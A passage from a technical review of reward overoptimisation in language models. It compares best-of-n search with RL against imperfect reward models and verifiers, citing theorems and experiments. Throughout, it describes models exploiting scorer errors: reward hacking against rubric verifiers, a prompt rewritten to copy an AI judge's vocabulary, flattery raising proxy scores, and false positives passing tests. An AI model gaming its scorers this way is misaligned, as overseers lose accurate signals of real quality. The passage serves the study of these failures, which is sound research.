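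A sharper proof could not remove this gap. For every n, Huang and colleagues construct a case with good coverage where best-of-n has a regret of order ε^(2/3) or more. The value of n has to be large enough to find good responses and small enough to avoid the scorer's mistakes, and no single value does both well in every case. They also give an algorithm that handles these two requirements separately and reaches the floor's rate.

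One theorem shows that for every sufficiently large n, there is a base model and a scorer with error at most ε² for which best-of-n loses roughly √(n·ε²). The scorer overrates responses so rare that a small search seldom draws them. The model and scorer may be different for each n, so the theorem doesn't imply that best-of-n eventually gets worse with every scorer, and some scorers don't rank any such responses at the top.

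### When a tuned search is nearly optimal

Best-of-n does much better under a stronger form of coverage. Let C∞ be the largest value of π*(y)/π_base(y) for any response, where C is only an average. Huang and colleagues prove that for n ≥ C∞, again up to constant factors,

regret ≤ R·e^(−n/C∞) + √(n·ε²)

The regret from drawing too few responses now falls exponentially with the number of responses, n. When n is about C∞·log(R/ε), the total regret is about √(C∞·ε²·log(R/ε)). This matches the lower bound, up to the logarithm and constants, whenever C∞ is close to C.

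The two coefficients are equal when responses are either right or wrong and the comparator returns the base model's correct answers in their original proportions. If the base model is right 1% of the time, both are 100, and the chance that n draws contain no correct answer is 0.99ⁿ, which is less than 1% for n = 460. The coefficients can differ widely when quality is graded. Suppose a comparator usually answers as the base model does, but 1% of the time gives a superb response that the base model writes once in a million tries. That response becomes 10,000 times as likely, so C∞ is 10,000, while C is only about 101. Best-of-n would need thousands of draws to imitate this comparator, and every draw adds to the risk from the imperfect scorer. Huang and colleagues expect C∞ to be generally far larger than C for long texts.

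Tasks with right and wrong answers are therefore the best case for best-of-n, but they still need a scorer that recognises the right ones. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes accurate verifiers as rare and gives the example of mathematics verifiers, which often accept only some of the valid answers. If a verifier only accepts or rejects, though, its mistakes need not make accuracy fall as draws are added. Suppose the base model is right 10% of the time, and the verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. Picking at random among accepted answers gives 55% accuracy with ten draws and 69% with fifty. Accuracy then stays at 69% with further draws. It doesn't fall, because a wrong answer can tie with a right one but can't outrank it.

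Reward models do rank wrong answers above right ones, and Huang and colleagues measured how this affects accuracy. They sampled about 20,000 responses per prompt from several small language models and ran best-of-8,192 with four public reward models. For Mistral-7B on grade-school maths, accuracy was 12% lower, in relative terms, than a single draw with the smallest reward model and 64% higher with the largest. On harder competition-style problems, it was 20% lower with the smallest and 102% higher with the largest.

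So the predicted decline occurs with a weak scorer, but a better one can still be useful after thousands of draws. To see why, the researchers plotted the scores for one maths problem. With the largest reward model, no wrong answer in the sample scored as high as the best right answer, so a large enough search would always return a right one. As n grows without limit, the result depends on whether the top-ranked response is good, and the scorer's average error hardly matters. Huang and colleagues conclude that their assumptions can be too pessimistic in such cases, though one problem is weak evidence of how common these cases are.

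### Counting wins instead of points

Mean squared error is an awkward measure for a reward model. Doubling all the model's scores changes the error but not which responses best-of-n chooses. People also supply comparisons rather than numbers, so nobody observes the true scores needed to calculate the error.

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) therefore replace both measures. They judge a search by its win rate, the probability that its response has a higher true score than a fresh draw from the base model, counting ties as half. They judge the scorer by its pairwise error, δ, the probability that it ranks two draws from the base model differently from the true score, again counting ties as half.

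A scorer's squared error and pairwise error can differ widely. If most responses are almost equally good, a tiny amount of noise scrambles their order, which makes the pairwise error large even though the squared error is small. If the proxy is ten times the true score, the pairwise error is zero, but the squared error can be very large.

Regret now means the comparator's win rate minus that of the search. For best-of-n, Sriraman and Block prove that, up to a constant factor,

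regret ≤ n·δ·log(1/δ) + E(M), with M = n/log(1/δ)

Here E(M) is the share of the comparator's probability that would be cut off if each response's probability were capped at M times its probability under the base model. For a comparator that draws at random from the best 1% of responses, E(M) is zero once M reaches 100. The term n·δ arises because the scorer misjudges a random pair with probability δ, and replacing one member of the pair with the winner of best-of-n makes a misjudgement at most n times as likely.

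They also prove a matching lower bound on regret. For any method based on sampling and scoring, there is a case with pairwise error at most δ where the method's regret is at least a constant times the smallest value of M·δ + E(M). Best-of-n with a well-chosen n matches this bound up to a logarithmic factor, so a more elaborate method of this kind can't do much better in the worst case. The proof assumes that no single response has positive probability, which is a fair approximation for long texts but not for one-word answers.

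This restores the case for best-of-n as a way to produce responses that people usually prefer, but not when n is set too high. Sriraman and Block stress that best-of-n still exploits the scorer when n is large. In the illustration, best-of-50 beats a single draw about 85% of the time, but best-of-1,000 does so only 36% of the time.

The result matters less when failures differ in severity, because a slightly worse response and a disastrous one count as the same loss in a win rate. If the exploit in the illustration had a true score of −500 instead of −5, the win rates would hardly change and about fifty draws would still be best by that measure, but the expected true score would be highest with no search. Sriraman and Block prove in an appendix that a small pairwise error does not, in general, limit the loss in expected score. They question whether a numerical true score even exists when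 people supply only comparisons. That doubt is reasonable for two versions of a poem but less convincing for medical advice, where most people would accept many slightly worse answers to avoid one dangerous one.

The guarantee is also too weak to be useful at realistic error rates. Regret in win rate can't exceed 1, and with a pairwise error of 25%, the product n·δ reaches 1 at n = 4. An error of one in a thousand still gives n·δ·log(1/δ) ≈ 0.7 at n = 100, before any constant factor. The illustrated scorer misranks a quarter of all pairs, but searching over fifty draws with it is still useful because most of its mistakes involve responses of similar quality. The theorem must also hold for scorers whose mistakes all involve the responses that the search will choose.

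Judges often compare a response with one from another system, such as GPT-4, rather than one from the base model. Sriraman and Block extend the guarantee to this case, but the term for scorer mistakes grows by a factor of L, the largest ratio of the other system's probability to the base model's for any response. L could be enormous for long answers from a much stronger system.

To stop a large n from doing harm, Sriraman and Block propose drawing n responses and returning a random one from the top 1/M of them. This is Taylor's quantilizer with q = 1/M. Its regret is at most a constant times E(M) + M·δ + 1/n. M controls the exposure to the scorer's mistakes and no longer depends on n, so extra draws only help. Someone still has to choose M, and they expect plain best-of-n to remain the usual method wherever people can tune n.

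### Errors with heavy tails

The shape of the error distribution matters as well as the average size of the errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy score as the true score plus an error and ask whether a limit on KL divergence keeps that error under control. The answer depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. Financial returns are a standard example, whereas normal distributions are light-tailed.

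With heavy-tailed errors, a model can reach any average proxy score with a KL divergence from the base model as close to zero as one likes. One can do this by making errors above a high threshold more common. Suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for x of at least 1. In the base model, errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses. Raising their frequency to 1% increases the average proxy score by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Raising the frequency of errors above a million to one in 100,000 gives the same increase with a divergence of 0.0003 nats.

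The trick works because the KL divergence is roughly the new frequency times the logarithm of the factor by which it has grown. As the threshold rises, the frequency needed for a given lift falls in inverse proportion, while the logarithm grows only slowly. If the error instead exceeds x with probability e^(−x), the logarithm grows as fast as the threshold, so a lift of 10 requires about 10 nats at either threshold.

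Kwa and colleagues also prove that when true scores are light-tailed, a tiny KL divergence can change their average only slightly. Together, the results show that a model can have an arbitrarily high proxy score and a true score no better than the base model's, which they call catastrophic Goodhart. They don't prove that training finds such models, and they think ordinary RL with a KL penalty is more likely to drive up both the proxy score and the KL divergence. They worry more about training with a fixed cap on KL, where they expect the model to use the allowed divergence on rare, extreme errors.

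Best-of-n can't carry out this construction with a modest n. If a kind of response has a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing on each draw, best-of-n needs at least ten million draws to return it 1% of the time.

A related theorem does apply to best-of-n when n is very large. Kwa and colleagues consider picking at random among all responses whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, as a quantilizer does. They assume that the error is independent of the true score, that the error's tail meets a condition slightly stricter than heaviness, and that the true score has a sufficiently lighter tail. Under these assumptions, as the threshold rises without limit, the average true score of the selected responses approaches the base model's average, because an extreme proxy score is almost always due to a very large error rather than to high quality.

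This result extends to best-of-n. Given the runner-up's score, the winner is a random response that scores higher than the runner-up. The runner-up's score therefore acts as the threshold, and it rises without limit as n grows. With heavy-tailed errors of this kind, an unlimited search does no better than a single draw. It also does no worse, unlike the search in the illustration, because independent errors favour bad responses no more than good ones.

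Kwa and colleagues also prove that raising the threshold makes the average true score grow without bound if the errors are independent, their tail is lighter than any exponential, and the true score has no upper limit. The column without exploits in the illustration is an example.

### Light tails are not enough

To see which case applies to real reward models, Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, and so did one reward model's scores for random strings of tokens. The other's scores for random strings were ambiguous. The researchers also searched directly for high-scoring strings, but the best one they found was very unlikely under the chat model. A model that returned it 1% of the time would diverge from the chat model by about 13 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02. They couldn't rule out strings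 that would raise the average more for the same divergence, since there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings.

Light-tailed scores are good evidence that RL with a KL penalty is safe from this particular failure. Developers can also guarantee this safety by bounding the scores, provided that the true score doesn't depend on rare extremes, as a trader's profits do. Light tails are weaker evidence that best-of-n is safe. Compressing heavy-tailed scores into the range from 0 to 1 removes the heavy tail but doesn't change their ranking, so the search returns the same overrated responses.

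The independence assumption is harder to defend. With light tails and independent errors, the theorems predict no overoptimisation, yet Gao and colleagues observed it in their experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality, but they acknowledge that the reward models in those experiments may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

They give an example in which a little dependence between the error and the true score is enough to undo the gains from selection. Suppose true scores are standard normal, and the scorer is exactly right except on middling responses, those with true scores between −1 and 1, where it adds a normal error with mean zero and standard deviation 2. The error averages zero at every level of quality and has light tails. But very high proxy scores come almost entirely from middling responses with large positive errors,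 because a true score of 5 is far rarer than an error of 5. As the threshold rises, the average true score of the selected responses falls back to zero, whereas with independent errors it would grow without bound.

Flattery is a more damaging kind of dependence because agreeing with a user's false belief can raise the proxy score but always makes the answer wrong.

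## Experiments with a known true score: best-of-n against reinforcement learning

The theorems limit how much a search can lose in the worst case, but experiments are needed to measure how much best-of-n and RL actually lose. These experiments need a true score for every response, and paying people for enough judgements is expensive. In 2022 Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by using a large reward model's scores as the true scores.

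### A reward model in place of people

This gold model had 6 billion weights. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the one with the higher gold score as better, and held back a tenth of the pairs for testing. They trained proxy reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion weights, on the other 90,000 pairs. They then used best-of-n and PPO to optimise GPT-3 models that had learned from human demonstrations against these proxies, and tracked the gold score. Only one set of PPO runs used a KL penalty.

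With both methods the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the change in gold score:

best-of-n: d · (α − β·d)

RL: d · (α − β·log d)

The term with α is the gain that optimisation would bring if the proxy stayed equally reliable at every distance from the starting model. The term with β is the loss that builds up as responses move away from the text on which the proxy learned. Gao and colleagues fitted both coefficients separately for each method, so an α for search and an α for RL aren't directly comparable. (The RL formula also has an infinite slope at d = 0, and they doubt that it holds very close to the starting model.)

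The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

An example with invented coefficients shows how differently the two curves bend. It uses α = 0.8 for best-of-n, α = 0.5 for RL, and β = 0.2 for both.

| KL | n that best-of-n needs | Gold gain, best-of-n | Gold gain, RL |
|---|---|---|---|
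| 1 nat | 6 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 4 nats | 147 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 9 nats | 22,000 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 16 nats | 24 million | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| 36 nats | about 10¹⁶ | −2.40 | 0.85 |

The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n, which is 4 nats here, and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for RL, about 20 nats. The worst scores in the best-of-n column wouldn't occur in practice, because nobody draws 24 million responses to one prompt, but an RL run can reach the same 16 nats if training continues.

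Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score declined more gently. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, even the large proxies did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion weights gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, having started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

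### Why KL is a poor common yardstick

RL took more KL divergence from the base model than best-of-n did, both to improve the gold score and to degrade it. This could equally favor search, which gets the same benefit while staying closer to the base model, or RL, which can move much further before it does harm. Both interpretations assume that a given KL divergence means the same thing under either method.

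Best-of-n changes the probabilities of responses only according to how they rank on the proxy score. In RL, each update starts from the result of the previous one, and without a KL penalty, the KL divergence from the base model grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Doubling the steps therefore quadruples the KL, whereas doubling n adds at most 0.69 nats. Some of the change RL makes is also unrelated to the score. For example, if the base model uses British spelling in half its responses and training happens to produce a model that always uses it, that change alone adds 0.69 nats, more than the total for best-of-4, without affecting the proxy score or the true score.

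Small movements away from the base model can do a lot of damage if they go in the wrong direction. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a rewritten prompt that raised the share of a system's explanations that passed an AI judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had the system copy the judge's preferred vocabulary, but its precision at finding defects stayed the same. Wahi argues that we can't rank training, selection and prompt-writing by vulnerability using only distance from the base model, because it also matters where the scorer's mistakes lie.

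Gao and colleagues therefore also plotted the gold score against the proxy score, which both methods raise directly. On this plot RL and best-of-n looked much more alike. At first RL had a larger gap between the proxy and gold scores, so it needed a bigger rise in the proxy score to match the gold score of best-of-n. Later it overtook best-of-n and peaked at a higher gold score.

For a given rise in the proxy score, best-of-n lost about as much to the scorer's mistakes as RL did, and its best result was worse, which counts against the claim that search is milder. FAR AI's researchers had favoured sampling partly because it stays closer to the base model, but closeness in KL turns out to be a poor guide to how much of the proxy gain is real. The same problem applies to *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), which reports that best-of-n often achieves higher win rates than RL with a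 KL penalty at the same KL.

Search still has two advantages. The np bound does not depend on KL, so it still holds. Best-of-n also takes a lot of compute to move far from the original model, which protects anyone with an ordinary compute budget from over-optimizing the proxy score.

Penalising KL didn't change the gold score at a given KL, so it gave no improvement in gold score over stopping the run earlier. It did raise the proxy score at a given KL, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. These results suggest that KL doesn't measure exploitation well, since penalising it should otherwise have helped. Gao and colleagues caution that the penalty's effect may be sensitive to the training settings.

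Their comparison also keeps the proxy fixed, whereas developers who train with RL can collect new labels and retrain it. If the coefficients stay constant and the distances d add up, splitting a run into k equal stages with a fresh reward model for each would add β·d·log k to the final gold score. The researchers derived this result from their formula and didn't test it. In the invented example, four stages at 16 nats would raise the RL gain from 0.89 to 2.00.

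### What people preferred

Two earlier OpenAI projects had used human judgments instead of a gold model. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisers with PPO under a range of KL penalties and had labellers compare the results with the reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. One of these summarisers had a KL of 250, which best-of-n would need about 10¹⁰⁹ draws to reach.

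They also ran best-of-n but did not compare it with PPO. Instead, they used it to compare their reward models with ROUGE, an automatic measure of how much wording a summary shares with a reference. Quality peaked sooner and much lower when they searched with ROUGE, so even a mild search can go wrong early if the scorer is bad.

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) directly compared the two methods in a system that answers questions by browsing the web. The researchers first trained GPT-3 to imitate people using a text-based browser, then optimised it against one reward model, using either reinforcement learning (RL) or best-of-n. With the largest model, people preferred the best-of-64 answer to the imitation model's answer 68% of the time, and the RL model's answer to the imitation model's 58% of the time. Applying best-of-n to the RL model gave little improvement over applying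 it to the imitation model.

Search clearly wins here, but possibly for reasons other than exploiting the scorer less. Best-of-64 browses and answers 64 times per question, so it uses far more computation to answer. Because the web is unpredictable, it also helps to make many attempts and pick one that found good pages. RL, unlike best-of-n, needs careful tuning. The researchers also point out that the reward model was trained mostly on answers from the imitator and best-of-n, which may have made it more robust against search than against RL.

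To reduce the need for human judges, the team trained a second reward model on separate data and used it for evaluation. They found that it predicted human preferences well except when they had optimised with RL. So RL, unlike best-of-n, seems to have produced answers that misled a reward model not used in its training.

### How much search the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but they found no simple law describing the effect. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves such a law for a simplified setting and then fits it to experimental results.

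In the simplified world there is a large stock of possible responses, whose true scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of them relevant. Someone has collected M comparisons before seeing the prompt, and K is the KL that a method may spend. No method can then raise the true score by more than

σ · √( 2·min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

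The two quantities inside the minimum come from separate arguments. The limit from K is easiest to see for best-of-n with a perfect scorer. The best of n draws from a normal distribution lies about σ√(2 log n) above average. The KL divergence K is close to log n, so the gain is about σ√(2K). This also explains the square root in Gao and colleagues' formulas.

The number of comparisons limits how much any method can gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons give no information for choosing among other responses, so picking one of those gains nothing on average. At best, a method finds the top response among the 2pM, which lies at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)) above average. Drawing more responses can't help without more information about them.

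Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow like log(pM), where pM is the number of comparisons that bear on the prompt. For best-of-n, K is roughly log n − 1, so the useful n grows roughly in proportion to pM. Ten times as much relevant data justifies about ten times as many draws. Comparisons about poems don't justify more draws for a medical question unless the reward model generalizes from one to the other.

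This gives only loose practical guidance, because nobody knows p and the matching guarantee is weaker than the ceiling. To show that a method can come close to the ceiling, the researchers take about √(2M) responses, compare every pair and pick the best relevant one. This guarantees a gain of the right order only up to K ≈ log(p√(2M)). With M = 300,000 and p = 1%, the ceiling stops rising at about 8.7 nats, or n = 16,000, and the guarantee at about 2 nats, or n = 20. The two limits differ by a factor of about four in nats but about 800 in n, which matters when choosing n.

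The theory also predicts when gains stop, but not when they turn into losses, because its guarantee assumes the best possible proxy, the average true score given the comparisons. Maximising that proxy can't lower the true score on average, but real reward models fall short of it.

The researchers used a reward model with 70 billion weights as the gold model. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a chat model and formed 300 pairs per prompt, 300,000 in all. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on between 600 and 300,000 of these pairs. They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gain in gold score that best-of-n reached at any n.

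For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. So returns from data diminish very fast. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by about 11%. The pattern held for the larger proxies and when the researchers added realistic noise that flipped a third of the labels, although the fit was a little worse. Plain log M fitted the smallest proxy about equally well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root.

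The experiments don't confirm the rule for n itself. Aouad and colleagues fitted how high the peak was, not which n produced it.

The researchers repeated everything with what they call policy tilting and found the same law. Tilting applies the ideal RL formula to the 8,192 responses already drawn, weighting each in proportion to an exponential of its proxy score. They didn't train a model in this experiment, so tilting could only reweight what the base model had written, and the result doesn't establish that search and RL training follow the same law. They name training a policy as a next step.

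### RL against verifiers that make mistakes

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question had a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as facts the answer should mention. A language model, the verifier, judged whether the answer met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. The weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83% of medical and 76% of scientific criteria. The strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% in both fields.

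At every checkpoint the researchers measured the exploitation rate, which is the share, by weight, of the verifier's newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected. With the weak verifier, this rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end.

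The growth in exploitation looks like the feedback loop that critics of RL describe, in which training keeps making the scorer's mistakes more common. However, the broad kinds of mistake hardly changed. The verifier credited a criterion when the answer met only part of it, merely implied the required point, or was only on the right general topic. Each kind accounted for about a third of the 53,447 cases, early and late in training and with both verifiers. A search over the base model's responses would presumably find the same kinds, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't run one.

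Developers can stop a reinforcement learning run before the panel's reward starts to fall, much as they can choose a modest n, but they need to know when to stop. The weak verifier's reward didn't indicate this, because it kept rising to the end. Mahmoud and colleagues found a better signal in the model's own probabilities. They had the model write answers with the rubric provided, then measured how much less likely those answers were without it. In every run, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's reward peaked.

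Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, explain how updates can come to favour exploits over correct answers even when the reward is identical. They assume a verifier that accepts every correct response (G) and also some wrong ones (H, for hacks), and rejects the rest (N). For each group, let s be the direction in which the weights must change to raise the logarithm of the group's probability fastest. If q is the share of hacks among accepted responses, idealised training with tiny exact steps makes q grow whenever

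(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q·|s_H − s_G|² > 0

The term with q represents the feedback loop. It is never negative, and at fixed s it increases as hacks become more common. The other term measures spillover. It is positive if an update that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct answers, and it can be negative enough to reverse the growth.

The smallest case has three responses, one of each kind, each with its own adjustable number for its log-probability. The spillover term then equals −1 and |s_H − s_G|² equals 2, so hacks gain on correct answers only if q is above one half, which means training favours whichever accepted response is already more common. In a real network the responses share weights, so the threshold can differ from one half. In one of Moya and colleagues' small simulations, correctness rose throughout when q started at 0.1, rose and then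 fell when it started at 0.3, and fell from the beginning when it started at 0.5.

The effect was most extreme in a small language model that replaced digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and every prompt contained a hint in which those two digits were right and the rest were wrong. Before RL, the researchers trained the model on 30% correct responses, 30% hacks and 40% rejected responses. After 20 rounds of RL, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

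Best-of-n should do far better here. If the base model reproduces the mixture and the search picks at random among accepted responses, the search is right half the time, however large n becomes. The ideal RL formula also gives one half, because it multiplies the probabilities of correct answers and hacks by the same factor. The collapse to 2.2% therefore comes from updating shared weights, which neither that formula nor the tilting experiment includes. This is the best evidence so far that training can be worse than search for reasons other than the amount of optimisation. But the researchers planted the hint and taught the model to copy it, the model was tiny by present standards, and the one-half figure for search was calculated rather than measured.

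More verifier feedback wouldn't have revealed the problem. Moya and colleagues prove that, without other information about correctness, the complete training record looks the same whether or not the accepted responses contain hacks. The same reasoning applies to search logs. When the team audited a random quarter of accepted responses and used the results to correct the updates, the digit model reached 95.2% correctness.

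### What a gold reward model cannot show

A gold model makes the true score easy to compute by defining it, so whatever the gold model overrates counts as quality. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't capture the mismatch between labels and what people want, such as when a robot hand learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. If a gold model reproduces the labellers' preference for agreement, a flattering response raises the true score in the experiment, and neither search nor RL appears to exploit anything.

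Nakano and colleagues' evaluation model predicted people's preferences under best-of-n but not under RL. If the gold model in the later experiments had the same weakness, RL's higher peak could be partly due to responses that the gold model scores highly but people wouldn't prefer. The proxies were also trained on the gold model's labels and came from the same GPT-3 family, so they probably resembled it more closely than they would have resembled human judges.

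A stronger judge doesn't remove the difficulty. Mahmoud and colleagues asked their panel to compare answers from the medical model that learned from the strong verifier with those of the base model. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, so an experimenter who treated the panel's rubric score as the true score would have reported an improvement. Without the rubric, the same three judges preferred the base model on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained model had gained 1.07 for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and very little of it penalised errors or padding.

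Averages over a sample also hide rare failures, even with a perfect gold model. Aouad and colleagues evaluated about a million responses, which is a large sample by the standards of the field. An exploit that the base model writes once in ten million responses has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample that size. A service that answers 100 million prompts with best-of-16 would generate it about 160 times.

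## Experiments with checkable outcomes: verifiers, tree search and robot control

A gold reward model may share the proxy's mistakes. In arithmetic, programming and simulated robotics, researchers can instead check the outcome directly, such as whether a final number matches the answer key, a program passes a thorough set of tests, or a robot arm touches a person's hand. The search uses only the scores of an imperfect scorer. Researchers can then use the check to count how often the search returns a real success and how often it returns a failure with a high score.

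### The turning point at 400 solutions

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI ran an early experiment of this kind in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They collected 8,500 grade-school maths problems into a set called GSM8K, which became a standard test. They trained a GPT-3 model on worked solutions, had it write 100 solutions to every training problem, and labelled each solution right or wrong by its final number. A second model, the verifier, learned from these labels to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. On a new problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions and the search returned the one with the highest estimated probability.

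The search used models with 6 billion weights each and slightly outperformed a model with 175 billion weights that had learned from the same problems and answered once. As the researchers increased the number of solutions per problem, accuracy rose up to 400 solutions and then began to fall. They suggest that the risk of finding "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier" eventually outweighs the benefits of search.

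The first model wrote such solutions even though nobody had trained it to get high scores from the verifier. They can't have been very rare, because by the np bound, a kind of solution that makes up 5% of the selected answers at n = 400 must turn up at least once in 8,000 attempts on average. Most of them were probably ordinary-looking mistakes that the verifier happened to score highly.

The verifier's training labels were imperfect, because a solution that reached the right number by bad reasoning counted as correct. The verifier also may not have checked the reasoning closely. Pairing a large solution-generating model with a small verifier worked much better than the reverse, so Cobbe and colleagues suspected that verifiers often rely on coarse cues.

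They also reduced their reliance on the single highest score by letting the top-ranked solutions vote on the final answer. With 100 solutions, accuracy was best when the top three to five voted, and with 3,200 it was best when about 30 voted. A wrong solution that the verifier scores highly has only one vote, so its answer wins only if other highly ranked solutions reach the same wrong answer.

### Why imperfect tests cap the gain

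A verifier that ranks solutions can put a wrong one above a right one. Software tests only accept or reject, so they avoid ranking errors, but they can still accept a wrong program. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied the simplest search with such tests, in which a model keeps writing programs until one passes. As the verifier, they used the original tests from two sets of programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They then checked whether programs were really correct using extended versions of these sets, which other researchers had written with many more tests.

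A false positive is a program that passes the original tests but fails the extended ones. In one task, the program had to return the positive numbers in a list. The faulty program converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers. Other false positives failed on an empty list or took too long on large inputs.

For a single task, let c be the probability that one attempt is correct, and f the probability that it is wrong but passes. The search returns the first program that passes, so

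P(correct, given that the search returns something) = c / (c + f)

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula, so making more attempts can't make a returned program more likely to be right. It only makes the search more likely to return a program.

This means a weak model cannot match some stronger models, however many attempts it makes. For example, if only 70% of the weak model's passing programs are correct, it cannot match a strong model whose first attempt is correct 80% of the time. Stroebl and colleagues found that several models could not match GPT-4o for this reason. Weaker models also had more false positives among their passing programs, so their ceilings were lower. Most of this effect came from tasks with poor tests.

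Across a whole set of tasks, the false-positive rate even grows with the number of attempts. To see why, suppose half the tasks are easy, with c = 80% and f = 1%, and half are hard, with c = 1% and f = 3%.

| Attempts allowed | Correct program | False positive | Nothing passes | Net value if a false positive costs as much as a correct program earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.5% | 2.0% | 57.5% | 0.385 |
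| 3 | 50.5% | 4.9% | 44.6% | 0.456 |
| 10 | 53.6% | 13.2% | 33.2% | 0.404 |
| 100 | 61.7% | 37.5% | 0.8% | 0.242 |

Three attempts are enough for nearly all the easy tasks. Later attempts go almost entirely to hard ones, where three out of four passing programs are wrong. The share of correct programs never falls, but if false positives are penalized, the extra attempts do more harm than good.

Stroebl and colleagues measured the same trade-off with real models. They gave a correct program a value of 1, a false positive a penalty between 0 and 8, and no program a value of 0, and they did not penalize computation. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they compared. With a high enough penalty, it was zero. False positives rose steeply with more attempts for the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 but much more gradually for the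 Code Llama models, and the researchers found no intuitive reason for the difference.

The search here stops at the first program that passes the tests and does not seek out gaps in them, so the false positives are mistakes the model would make anyway. Stroebl and colleagues also warn about training reasoning models on solutions that passed such tests, because the false positives then become training data.

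### When the score steers the writing

Best-of-n and resampling score only finished solutions, while beam search scores partial solutions at every step, keeps the best few (the beam) and extends each in several ways, much as TreeBoN does. As *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) points out, the reward model then influences what the language model writes as well as which response the search returns, so the best way to use computation depends on the reward model.

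*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) compares beam search with best-of-n on questions sorted by difficulty, using a process reward model and budgets of 4 to 256 generations. On the two easiest levels, beam search did worse as the budget grew, but best-of-n did not. On levels three and four, beam search consistently beat best-of-n.

The paper's explanation is that the verifier already judges most solutions to easy questions correctly, so further optimisation gains little and mainly amplifies the irrelevant features that the verifier has learned to reward. On harder questions, guidance presumably leads the model to correct solutions that independent draws would miss. The same search with the same verifier therefore improved answers to harder questions but exploited the verifier's errors on easy ones.

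In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) seem to report the reverse, with search failing worst on hard problems. They ran beam search with two language models of 7 billion weights each. The search was guided by either a process reward model or an outcome value model, which estimates the chance that a partial solution will end in the right answer. They compared this with repeated sampling, which draws full solutions independently, and counted a problem as solved if any finished solution was right. The table shows how far beam search was ahead (+) or behind (−) on competition-style problems.

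| Verifier and number of finished solutions | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 3 | Level 5 (hardest) | Level 5, with no training on that level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome value model, 1 | +11.6% | +21.3% | +7.0% | +1.2% |
| Outcome value model, 32 | −3.1% | −15.6% | −23.9% | −32.8% |
| Process reward model, 1 | +8.5% | +12.1% | +2.5% | +5.0% |
| Process reward model, 32 | −11.6% | −42.5% | −37.8% | −39.1% |

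Beam search starts ahead of repeated sampling but ends far behind it, even though the comparison favored beam search. For every solution it kept, beam search wrote eight candidates at each step, so it produced roughly eight times as much text as repeated sampling did for the same number of finished solutions.

The two results are compatible because the comparisons counted correct solutions differently. In the 2024 comparison, the verifier also chose the answer for best-of-n, so a correct solution counted only if the verifier selected it. Yu and colleagues counted every correct solution that repeated sampling produced, chosen or not. On a hard problem, beam search can therefore return a better single answer than best-of-n but produce fewer correct solutions than repeated sampling. The second comparison matters most where a reliable checker makes the final choice, as in formal proofs.

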